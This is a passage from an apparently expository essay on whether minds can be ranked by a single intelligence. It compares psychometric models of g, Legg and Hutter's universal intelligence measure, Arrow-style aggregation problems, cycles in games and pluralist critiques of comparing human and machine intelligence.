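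The model explains the effects of brain damage more easily than sampling theory does. Two abilities may have supported each other throughout childhood yet work separately in the adult, so an injury can destroy one and spare the other. The model also fits the psychologist Nancy Bayley's 1949 finding that scores in the first three years of life predict almost nothing about scores at 18. In the model, growth rates and starting levels affect early performance but not adult performance.

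The model has more trouble with other evidence. Tests with higher loadings on *g* tend to be more heritable, and the model reproduces this only if the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, at 0.01 to 0.09, which amounts to adding a small common cause. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued that *g* is already stable in children of about three, when, according to the model, mutual support should still be building it up. Van der Maas and colleagues had shown that stronger links, at 0.065, make a stable general factor appear very early. But the equations above imply that 16 processes linked so strongly would end up correlating at 0.99, far more than mental tests do, so stronger links don't seem to be a workable answer to Gignac. Van der Maas and a colleague later replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong.

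The best-known direct test followed people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a reasoning test with visual patterns. They tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later and modelled each person's gains as

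change in vocabulary = *β* × first vocabulary score + *γ* × first reasoning score,

with a matching equation for reasoning. A negative *β* means that people who start high gain less. Mutualism predicts a positive *γ* in both equations. A rival account, investment theory, holds that people invest reasoning ability in acquiring knowledge, and it predicts a positive *γ* only for vocabulary. In the *g* model, neither ability affects the other, and both rise because *g* rises.

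Both values of *γ* were positive. In standard units, they were 0.20 for vocabulary predicting gains in reasoning and 0.14 for reasoning predicting gains in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted the data almost perfectly. By a measure that penalises extra complexity, it was about 20 million times more likely than either rival to be the best of the three.

That ratio compares three particular models and is not the probability that mutualism is true. The links are modest, accounting for about 4 and 2 percent of the differences in gains. Noise in the tests could also produce some of the pattern. Among people who got the same reasoning score the first time, those with larger vocabularies are more likely to have scored below their usual level, because the two abilities correlate, so they will tend to do better on the retest even if vocabulary does nothing for reasoning. A *g* model that allowed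 for this noise and for lasting skills specific to each test would also predict some cross-links. Kievit and colleagues acknowledged that two tests made for a simplistic version of *g*, and thought it most likely that *g* and mutual support operate together.

Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, list six studies, including this one, that favour mutualism over *g*. Van der Maas proposed mutualism and co-wrote several of the studies, so more tests by its opponents would be useful.

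### Process overlap

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It resembles sampling theory, but the shared elements are mostly executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Verbal, spatial and numerical problems all require some of these processes, and each kind also requires more specific ones, such as mentally rotating a shape in spatial problems.

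The theory differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Thomson added them up, whereas Kovacs and Conway multiply. In a simplified form, the chance of solving a problem is

*P*(correct) = *P*(executive part succeeds) × *P*(specific part succeeds),

where each part succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)). Here *θ* is the person's level on the relevant processes and *b* is the level the problem demands. Someone 2.2 units above the specific demand passes that part with probability 0.9. If she is exactly level with the executive demand, she passes that part with probability 0.5 and solves the problem with probability 0.45. No improvement in her specific skill can lift her above 0.5. The executive part is a bottleneck, whereas in Spearman's sum enough specific skill can make up for any shortage of *g*. (In the full equation, processes of the same kind do add up and can compensate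 for one another, and only different kinds multiply.)

The theory requires different tests to share different executive processes, because if all tests shared one process, it would be a common cause and Spearman would be right. Suppose a verbal test requires keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, a spatial test requires ignoring distractions and switching between rules, and a numerical test requires switching between rules and keeping a goal in mind. Each process succeeds with probability 0.9 in half the population and 0.5 in the other half, independently of the others. A person's chance of success on a test is the product of their probabilities for the two processes it requires. These chances have a variance of 0.0408 on each test and a covariance of 0.0196 for each pair of tests, so every pair correlates at 0.48. Factor analysis would find a general factor even though no process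 is used in all three tests.

Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, tested whether executive processes are separate in this way. They reanalysed data on 228 adults who had taken 18 intelligence subtests, covering reasoning, clerical speed and memory. The same adults had also done one task that required sustained attention, one that required ignoring misleading arrows, and one that measured how fast they made simple choices. If the overlap theory is right, each kind of attention should explain a different part of *g*. But what the three tasks had in common explained about a quarter of the variation in *g*, and no task explained anything beyond that.

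The researchers then removed what reasoning, speed and memory all shared and examined the remaining correlation between each pair. If different executive processes explained different pairs, controlling for attention should have lowered particular correlations, but it hardly changed any of them. Both results seem to fit a common cause better than overlapping processes. Troche and colleagues still called it premature to reject the theory, because they had measured only two kinds of attention, and only through reaction times. Tests of working memory or switching between rules might give different results.

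According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019), Kan and colleagues found that networks, in which tests connect directly to one another, fit intelligence data better than models that put *g* at the top. They also proposed that the hierarchical *g* model is a special case of a network model. If so, a network has an advantage because it has more freedom to fit the data. A good fit also wouldn't show whether mutualism or process overlap is right, because both predict a network.

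### Why correlations cannot choose between the models

If all tests correlate at 0.5, the explanation could be a general ability on which every test loads at 0.71, tests that each use half the bonds, or 16 processes that support one another at about 0.05. All three would produce practically identical tables of correlations. A larger sample would not help tell them apart, because it would only give more precise estimates of the same correlations. Data can rule out some versions, as happened to Spearman's original model when tetrad differences were not zero, but supporters of the three explanations can then add narrower factors, groups of bonds or uneven links, respectively.

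Loadings also don't show which abilities matter most. In simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, a process had the highest loading on *g* whether it strongly influenced all the others or they all strongly influenced it. A high loading for working memory could therefore mean that it improves other abilities or that they improve it.

The notebook page *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the scores as well as their correlations. If three tests measured only one factor and random error, everyone's expected scores would lie on a single line in three-dimensional space. Thomson's model has no such restriction when there are more bonds than tests. This might distinguish sampling from a pure one-factor model, but most believers in *g* also accept lasting specific skills, which would move expected scores off the line too.

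Experiments are more promising, because the models disagree about what happens when someone changes one ability. Suppose again that all tests correlate at about 0.5 and that training produces a lasting gain of 6 points on one of them. The worked examples above then imply the following gains on another test:

| Model | What the training improves | Gain on another test |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A skill specific to the trained test | 0 |
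| Common cause | *g* itself | 6 |
| Mutualism | The limit of one process out of 16 | 1 |
| Sampling | Some of the bonds the trained test uses | 3 |
| Process overlap | One executive process | About 6 if the other test needs it, otherwise 0 |

As van der Maas and colleagues noted in 2017, learning in one area often transfers only weakly, and mostly to related abilities. This is evidence against simple sampling, which predicts that half the gain will carry over. It is consistent with a common cause if training improves only specific skills, and with mutualism if the links between abilities are weak or join only some of them. Mutualism could also explain weak transfer in another way. In that model, the final levels of abilities depend on their limits and the links between them, but not on their starting levels, so gains from a burst of practice should fade if the practice doesn't change the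 ability's limit. A serious test of the model would therefore have to change the limit or follow children while they are still growing.

In mutualism, processes start out unrelated and correlations build up over time, so a strong general factor in infancy would count against it. Studies of babies aged 7 and 12 months have found much lower correlations than in older children, as the model predicts, though it is hard to find tests for babies that measure the same abilities as tests for adults. Van der Maas and colleagues said the most direct refutation of their model would be a measurable property of people that correlates perfectly with *g*. Nobody has found one, which weakens the common-cause view somewhat, but *g* could have a cause that nobody yet knows how to measure.

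The evidence so far doesn't settle which model is right. The developmental data suggest that abilities support one another to some extent, the attention data look more like the effect of a common cause, and it seems unlikely that any test uses only one element of the mind. Van der Maas and colleagues thought that a full explanation might need parts of all the models. Such a mixture would make *g* partly a cause of the correlations and partly a summary of them, which isn't enough to show that intelligence is one real quantity.

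### Ranking people by an index

If sampling or mutualism fully explains the correlations between tests, *g* is only an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) argues that looking for a gene or a brain area "for *g*" would then be like looking for a gene for health. It adds that no weighting of the tests would be uniquely correct, so people would have to choose weights for a purpose, such as predicting success at school or work. The score could even include the number of books a person owns if that served the purpose.

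This makes a ranking by intelligence depend partly on which tests are chosen, though the choice has a limited effect on how people are ranked. Suppose two batteries each contain ten different tests, and all twenty tests correlate at 0.5. The two totals then correlate at 0.91 and put about 86 percent of pairs of people in the same order. Without the variation specific to each test, they would agree perfectly. The calculation uses only the correlations, so it holds whether they come from *g*, from shared bonds or from mutual support. The rival models therefore also predict the close agreement between the Dutch seamen's test batteries, which seemed to be the best evidence for a common cause. If the tests were uncorrelated, the two totals would put a pair in the same order only half the time, so an index that ranks people consistently may not do so for a population whose scores correlate differently.

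### Differences between people and processes within them

A factor describes how people differ, and Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that a model of such differences does not by itself justify conclusions about processes within a person. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled, but any given typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. A researcher who knew only the correlation across people might wrongly conclude that she would make fewer mistakes by typing faster. Likewise, the amount of practice may explain much of why some people play chess better than others, as van der Maas and colleagues pointed out in 2017, but it explains almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move.

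Even a one-factor model that fit human test scores perfectly would not show that each person's mind contains a general problem-solver. The common cause could be something as diffuse as the health of nerve cells, which affects every mental process but does no reasoning itself. Applying the factor to another kind of mind, such as an animal's or a machine's, requires a further inference, because that mind may have different parts and different links between them.

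Mutualism shows how badly that step can fail. In the basic model, the support matrix *M* is the same for everyone, so people's final levels differ only because their limits do. Suppose two species each have 16 mental processes with the same average limit of 3, but in the first species each process supports every other with a strength of 0.05, while in the second there is no support. The first species will average 12 on every process and the second will average 3. With the spread of limits that van der Maas and colleagues used in their simulation, practically every member of the first species will be better at everything than every member of the second. Psychologists in the first species would find a strong general factor within their own species, but it would track the sum of a person's limits, which is the same on average in both species.

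## Scales built by weighting tasks

If *g* is only an index, its tests and weights are a matter of choice, and some computer scientists make that choice openly. They list tasks, weight each one and add up the results. The resulting scale ranks any two minds even if no single quantity inside them explains their scores, but the weights are hard to justify.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most ambitious scale of this kind covers every task a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys, and an environment is anything that responds to them, such as a maze or a game of chess. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent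 then chooses an action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible, so a researcher can set it any goal by deciding what earns reward.

The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^−*K*(*μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all environments *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

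Environments have to be weighted unequally, since there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weighting environments by simplicity gives higher scores to agents that reason this way.

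Every agent gets a score, so any two can be compared. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score by definition. *K* can't be computed either, so exact scores can't be calculated.

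Legg and Hutter thought people might not score far above some learning algorithms on this scale, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. If so, a machine could surpass humans on the scale while being unable to do most of what humans do, which is not what people usually mean by superhuman intelligence.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. An agent may be right to expect simple explanations, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, add that any set of weights assumes that environments are commensurable, so that reward lost in one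 can be made up in another.

### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure all lengths in its language. Any such machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator. If the translators between two machines take up at most *c* bits, each environment's complexity differs by at most *c* bits between them. A difference of *c* bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2ᶜ, so ten bits change it by a factor of 1,024. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the same point about predicting data, where a change of machine preserves the form of the guarantees, but the constants in them may be large because they grow exponentially with the translator's length.

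Two environments are enough to show how the choice of machine affects a ranking. Suppose that on one machine the program for a maze is 3 bits long and the program for a card game is 5 bits long, and that on another machine the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
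| Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.059 | 0.097 |

On the first machine, the maze has a weight of 1/8 and the card game has a weight of 1/32, which gives P twice Q's score. Swapping the weights puts Q ahead by nearly as much, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected little effect on highly capable agents if both machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that in general the effect has no limit. They describe an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. One action leads to "heaven", with full reward for ever, and any other leads to "hell", with none. A legitimate choice of machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999,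 and every other agent scores below 0.001. Anyone who knows an agent's first action, including AIXI's, can therefore put that agent close to the bottom by choosing a machine that favours an environment where that action leads to hell. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine puts it as close to the top as one likes. This proof uses an environment that sends an agent to hell as soon as it departs from the favoured agent's behaviour.

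Defenders of the measure reply that nobody would choose such a machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the problem "more of a philosophical nuisance" and suggests using only natural machines, which have no extreme biases. One test counts a machine as natural if a short program can translate between it and some machine that everyone accepts. Leike and Hutter object that this test still depends on the choice of the accepted machine. The test is also too weak, because a machine that ranks agents by their first action can pass it. The heaven-and-hell environment takes only a short program to describe, and cutting the weight of all other environments to a thousandth takes only about ten bits.

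*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on a Schelling point, a reference machine that stands out enough for everyone to settle on it, after which the exact choice matters little. This is convincing for prediction, where a predictor that starts from an odd machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers as data come in. An intelligence score can't be corrected this way, because no amount of data about an agent shows that an environment had the wrong weight. Averaging over machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging over all machines leads to the same class of weightings as choosing one. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) makes the more radical proposal of using the physical universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the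 smallest device that can compute it. That would remove the arbitrary choice, but it makes the scores even harder to find.

The best defence of such scales is an experiment by Legg and Veness (2011). In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they generated random programs in a language with eight basic instructions, treated each program as an environment and averaged the rewards that each of several learning agents earned. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected, with an approximation of AIXI first. The results changed little when they varied the number of symbols used by the machine running the programs, or the order in which it reported observations and rewards. With fewer rounds, however, the approximation of AIXI no longer came first. Legg and Veness described the overall result as one data point, but were encouraged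 that it came from the first machine they had tried.

The experiment shows that a sensible machine can give sensible results. But all the variants were small changes to one machine, and several agents were refinements of simpler ones, so most weightings would probably have ranked the agents in the same order. A harder test would use agents with different strengths, like A and B in the table of imaginary systems.

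### Comparisons that hold for every weighting

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Suppose profile *x* dominates profile *y*, meaning that it is at least as good on every ability. Then, for any non-negative weights, each weighted difference *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) is zero or more, so *x*'s total is at least as high as *y*'s. Conversely, if every non-negative weighting gives *x* at least as high a total, then so does the one that puts all the weight on a single ability. This is true for each ability in turn, so *x* dominates *y*. People who won't choose between weightings can therefore rank *x* at least as high as *y* only when *x* dominates *y*.

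People who can rule out some weightings get more comparisons. The economist Amartya Sen recommended this intersection approach, which keeps only those comparisons on which all the admissible weightings agree. Take the earlier profiles A = (9,3,5), B = (4,8,5) and C = (10,9,6), for mathematics, vision and planning, and add a fourth, D = (6,4,3). C dominates D too. D beats A on vision and B on mathematics, so dominance can't rank it against either of them. Now suppose everyone agrees that each ability should count for at least a quarter of the total. The most extreme weightings left give one ability a half and the other two a quarter each:

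| System | Mathematics counts half | Vision counts half | Planning counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8.75 | 8.50 | 7.75 |
| A | 6.50 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| B | 5.25 | 6.25 | 5.50 |
| D | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

All other admissible weightings are mixtures of these three, so a comparison that holds in every column holds for every admissible weighting. D is now below both A and B. The order of A and B is still open, because A's total exceeds B's by five times the difference between the weights of mathematics and vision. To settle it, people would have to agree on which of those two abilities matters more, but not on exact weights.

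Unlike dominance, the extra comparisons can depend on how the levels are labelled. Squaring the vision levels, for example, moves D ahead of A when vision counts for half. The quarter rule makes sense only if a point of vision is a fixed amount that can be traded against a point of mathematics.

The approach also does little to rank agents if it allows all environments and all reference machines. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. For each of these environments, some reference machine gives it nearly all the weight. *Realism about the external world* (2026) deals with the arbitrary choice of machine in a theory of prediction by counting only predictions that hold on every machine.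 Applied to intelligence, that rule would rank no agent above any other. Any useful ranking therefore has to leave out some environments or weightings, and people have to justify leaving them out with reasons from outside the mathematics.

Ordinary AI testing involves the same choice, even when nobody mentions weights. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that reporting average accuracy assumes that all the questions are equally informative. Item response models place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. They can give two AI models with the same accuracy different ability scores if the two get different questions wrong. The research group Epoch AI fits a scale of this general kind to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

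Philosophers of language have studied the same structure in everyday words. "Healthy" is a multidimensional adjective, since a person's health depends on the heart and joints, among other things. On one established theory, Suzy is at least as healthy as Bill only if every admissible way of making "healthy" precise that counts Bill as healthy also counts Suzy as healthy. Like the intersection approach, this leaves some pairs unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, think the theory mistakes vagueness for incompleteness. Suppose Suzy's joints are somewhat worse than Bill's, and her heart improves in tiny steps from much worse than his to much better. She starts out less healthy than Bill and ends up healthier, but no particular step seems to be the one where she overtakes him. Vague words like "tall" behave the same way. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are therefore sympathetic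 to the view that one of the two is always at least as healthy as the other, even when there is no fact about which.

If "intelligent" works in the same way, minds could be "totally-ordered", in Müller's phrase, even though nobody could ever say whether A or B is ahead. This makes little practical difference, since someone choosing between A and B gets no answer on either view.

### Votes across abilities

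A researcher who distrusts weights might instead call one system more intelligent than another if it is better on most abilities. This majority rule uses only the order of the levels, so squaring them makes no difference. Unlike dominance, it ranks every pair of systems if the number of abilities is odd and there are no ties, but the rankings can form a cycle. For example, three new systems could have the profiles X = (3,2,1), Y = (1,3,2) and Z = (2,1,3). Y beats X on the second and third abilities, X beats Z on the first and second, and Z beats Y on the first and third. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) explains that "longer more often than" need not be transitive, even though "longer than" is.

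The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer voting rule escapes all such trouble. His theorem is about voters who rank candidates, but the mathematics is the same if abilities rank systems. It assumes that there are at least three systems and finitely many abilities, and that the rule may use only the order of the systems on each ability. The rule must meet these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
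- It produces a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed.
- If one system is better than another on every ability, the rule puts it higher.
- The order of two systems depends only on how each ability ranks those two.
- No single ability decides every comparison in which it isn't tied.

No rule meets them all. Each of the familiar ones gives something up:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
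| Majority of abilities | Transitivity |
| Dominance | Completeness |
| Mathematics first, others to break ties | The ban on a deciding ability |
| One point for each rival beaten on each ability | Independence from other systems |

The last rule is similar to averaging a model's rank across benchmarks, as some leaderboards do. Suppose P beats Q on two tests out of three, which gives P two points and Q one. Then two weaker systems join. Both score below P and Q on the first two tests, but on the third they score below Q and above P. Q now leads by seven points to six, although neither P nor Q has changed.

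Arrow's theorem only rules out a method that works for every conceivable set of rankings, so it doesn't imply that real systems will produce cycles. Cycles will be rarer if the same systems tend to do well on most tests.

### How cardinal scores escape Arrow's theorem

Adding up weighted scores meets all the other conditions on the list if at least two abilities have positive weight. The theorem does not rule this method out, because it uses more information than the order of the levels. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, explain that Arrow treated each person's welfare as only ordinal and not comparable with anyone else's, and that later theorists, beginning with Sen, allowed richer information.

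A weighted sum of abilities is meaningful only if a gain on one ability has a definite size compared with a gain on another. An interval scale for each ability doesn't guarantee this. If A and B both total 17, with vision scores of 3 and 8, halving the unit of vision doubles those scores and changes the totals to 20 and 25. Legg and Hutter meet the condition by measuring success in every environment as a reward between 0 and 1 and treating equal rewards as equally valuable.

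Multiplying the levels avoids the need for a common unit, but only if each ability has a true zero and every level is positive. A's product is 135 and B's is 160. Measuring vision in units half as large doubles both products but doesn't change their order. However, the result still depends on how the abilities are weighted, because the weights become exponents. If mathematics counts twice, the products are 1,215 for A and 640 for B, which puts A ahead.

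Different abilities may be measured on different types of scale. An AI system's speed has a true zero, while judges may only be able to rank the quality of its essays. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the economist Anna Khmelnitskaya, according to which plausible conditions for combining different types of scale cannot all be met. They argue that the theorem relies on an overly restrictive view of measurement, but they don't recommend a particular method of combining the scales.

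### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem also fails when there are infinitely many voters, and Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, uses this to rank agents without any weights. Each environment in an infinite list votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A free ultrafilter then decides which sets of environments are winning blocs. It has to follow these rules:

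- The empty set doesn't win, and neither does any single environment.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc also wins.
- The overlap of two winning blocs wins.
- For every set, either it or its complement wins.

The overlap rule prevents cycles. If one agent beats a second on a winning bloc, and the second beats a third on another winning bloc, then the first beats the third on the overlap, which is also a winning bloc. Majority voting among X, Y and Z violates this rule, because any two abilities form a winning bloc, but two such blocs may share only one ability, which is not a winning bloc. The last rule ensures that any two agents are either ranked or tied. Alexander gets a complete and transitive ranking of all deterministic agents in which no single environment decides the whole ranking.

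Nobody can use Alexander's ranking in practice, because it depends on a free ultrafilter. Free ultrafilters can be proved to exist, but in a precise sense it is impossible to exhibit one, and different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently. With a finite list of environments, which is all that anyone can test, the method reduces to comparing agents in a single environment. The ranking also does not reward versatility. Alexander shows that if an agent always behaves like one of two others, choosing between them by what it observes, then it ties with one of the two. Even if it chose the better of the two in every environment, it would rank no higher than the higher-ranked one, whereas under Legg and Hutter's formula it could score well above both.

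### Cycles in head-to-head games

Another way to rank systems without choosing tasks or weights is to let them play against one another. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied whether wins and losses put strategies in a consistent order in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses strange players that each encode their own number in their opening moves and read their opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both players then follow a table that determines which of them loses on purpose. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. The proof requires only that the players can exchange enough information while either of them can still win.

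Such strategies would lose to anyone who was trying to win. Czarnecki and colleagues also sampled about 1,000 more ordinary players per game, mostly programs that looked ahead to different depths, including some that were trying to lose. In all nine real games, cycles were most common among mid-level players and became much rarer towards the top, which gives the picture its spinning-top shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in real-world chess by counting cycles of three. These samples can't represent all possible strategies, and the Go board had only nine points, but the results suggest that the strongest players of such games can almost be ranked in a single order.

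Not every game has this shape. In the game of Blotto, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields and wins those where she has more. The profiles of X, Y and Z are three ways of placing six soldiers on three battlefields, and they beat one another in the same cycle in Blotto. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the variety of strategies a Blotto player has to mix keeps growing at higher levels of play. Players can't escape the cycles by getting stronger on every battlefield, because a soldier sent to one is missing from another. AI developers face such a trade-off only while their resources are fixed. With more computing power or better methods, they may be able to improve every ability at once.

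## The case that abilities are too many to rank, and the reply from dominance

All these methods assume that an overall ranking of minds is worth having. Pluralists think abilities are too many and too uneven to rank overall, and some conclude that machines could never become "more intelligent than humans" because the phrase doesn't mean anything.

### Animals that nobody can put in order

In his *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website), the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence has no single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a blue whale, and said there was no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which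 no human could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. A sympathetic commentary in *The New Atlantis* made the same argument, noting that dogs respond to people's tone of voice and body language in ways that chimpanzees can't, and that crows use tools in ways that dogs can't.

Kelly compares the ranking of minds to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans at the top. He rejects the ladder because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as people. This argument supports his case less than the animal examples do, because species that have been evolving for equally long can still be ranked on a particular trait, as elephants and mice can be by size.

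The animals are good evidence that dominance leaves many species incomparable, but they don't show that an overall comparison is meaningless. Kelly allows that all eight animals might have the same general intelligence, and objects that nobody has a way to measure it. That is a reason to doubt any particular ranking, but a comparison can be meaningful without a way to measure it, as when people told hot days from cold ones before there were thermometers.

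### Gardner's separate intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner made the related claim that people have no all-purpose machinery for processing information, only a readiness to perform various specific operations. He called the resulting abilities separate "intelligences", including linguistic, musical and spatial ones.

If these abilities were independent, people's scores on them would not correlate. But the scores described earlier do correlate, even between music and school subjects, and so do Carroll's broad abilities. The New Atlantis conceded in a postscript that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, though it didn't think this undermined Kelly's point.

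Gardner's abilities can still be distinct even if they are correlated, as height and weight are. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, and *g* leaves about half of the variation in test scores unexplained. Social skill and bodily coordination, which ordinary test batteries mostly leave out, may also correlate less with the other abilities. But a pluralist can't assume that human abilities are nearly unrelated.

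### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel apply the pluralist case to machines in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, published in February 2026. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any list or weighting of environments would be arbitrary.

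Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who divides cognition into types of task, gives each a weight and measures a system on all of them. The scoring rule might be sophisticated, with a severe penalty for incompetence at anything important. Suppose this rule, Model X, gives the system an intelligence score of 3.56. They hold that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

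Two scales can differ in their numbers and still agree on every ranking, so the objection is serious only if X and Y put systems in different orders. They can do so for A and B in the first table, which are incomparable, but not for A and C, because C dominates A. Raising A's abilities is enough to turn its profile into C's, so any model whose score never falls when an ability improves must put C at least as high as A, whether or not it uses weights.

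Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect few comparisons between humans and machines to be so clear. They use "familiar intelligence" for intelligence that resembles our own and "strange intelligence" for AI. A strange intelligence can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and it can combine brilliance with bizarre mistakes within a single domain. Researchers have altered pictures in ways that people can't see and caused image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows, to mislabel them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a program that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle reveals only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in humans. If intelligence formed a single scale, the mistake would have to place the program far below us. By their reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test is also little evidence of what else it can do.

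How far that holds depends on how strongly machines' abilities correlate, which researchers can measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite Gardner's claim that human skills correlate poorly, but the test data above are evidence against it.

They build on Susan Schneider's work on "savant" systems, which are far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. Schneider reserves the term "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Chatbots are general in a looser sense, because they handle many topics flexibly, but their developers would have to weaken some of their abilities before they could pass for human. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to appear before a superhuman one could be caught off guard.

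Someone who believes in a single scale can accept this warning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that every hiker who reaches a summit passes the three-quarter mark, but hikers can take different paths. A machine could likewise match humans overall without resembling a human. Their own view is more radical, since they deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

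In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether even humans have general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and that they are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but wrote that an architecture is general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and large AI models both come close to that. He also found it amazing that humans had invented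 chess at all, since they evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that a brain with unlimited time and memory might be able to compute anything, but real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

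LeCun and Hassabis mean different things by "general", and neither meaning helps us compare minds. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop running a suitable learning program might be general in Hassabis's sense. No finite system would be general in the sense that LeCun and his co-authors attack.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every problem. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a string of three 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. Each of the four possible beginnings has two possible endings, and any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every rule therefore succeeds on exactly four of the eight possible strings, and no rule dominates another.

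The result changes if some strings never occur. Suppose only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur. The rule "repeat the last digit" is then always right, while "always predict 0" is right only on 000 and 100, so the first rule dominates the second. Similarly, the theorem rules out a learner that beats humans at every conceivable problem, but it leaves open whether a machine could beat them at all the problems people actually face.

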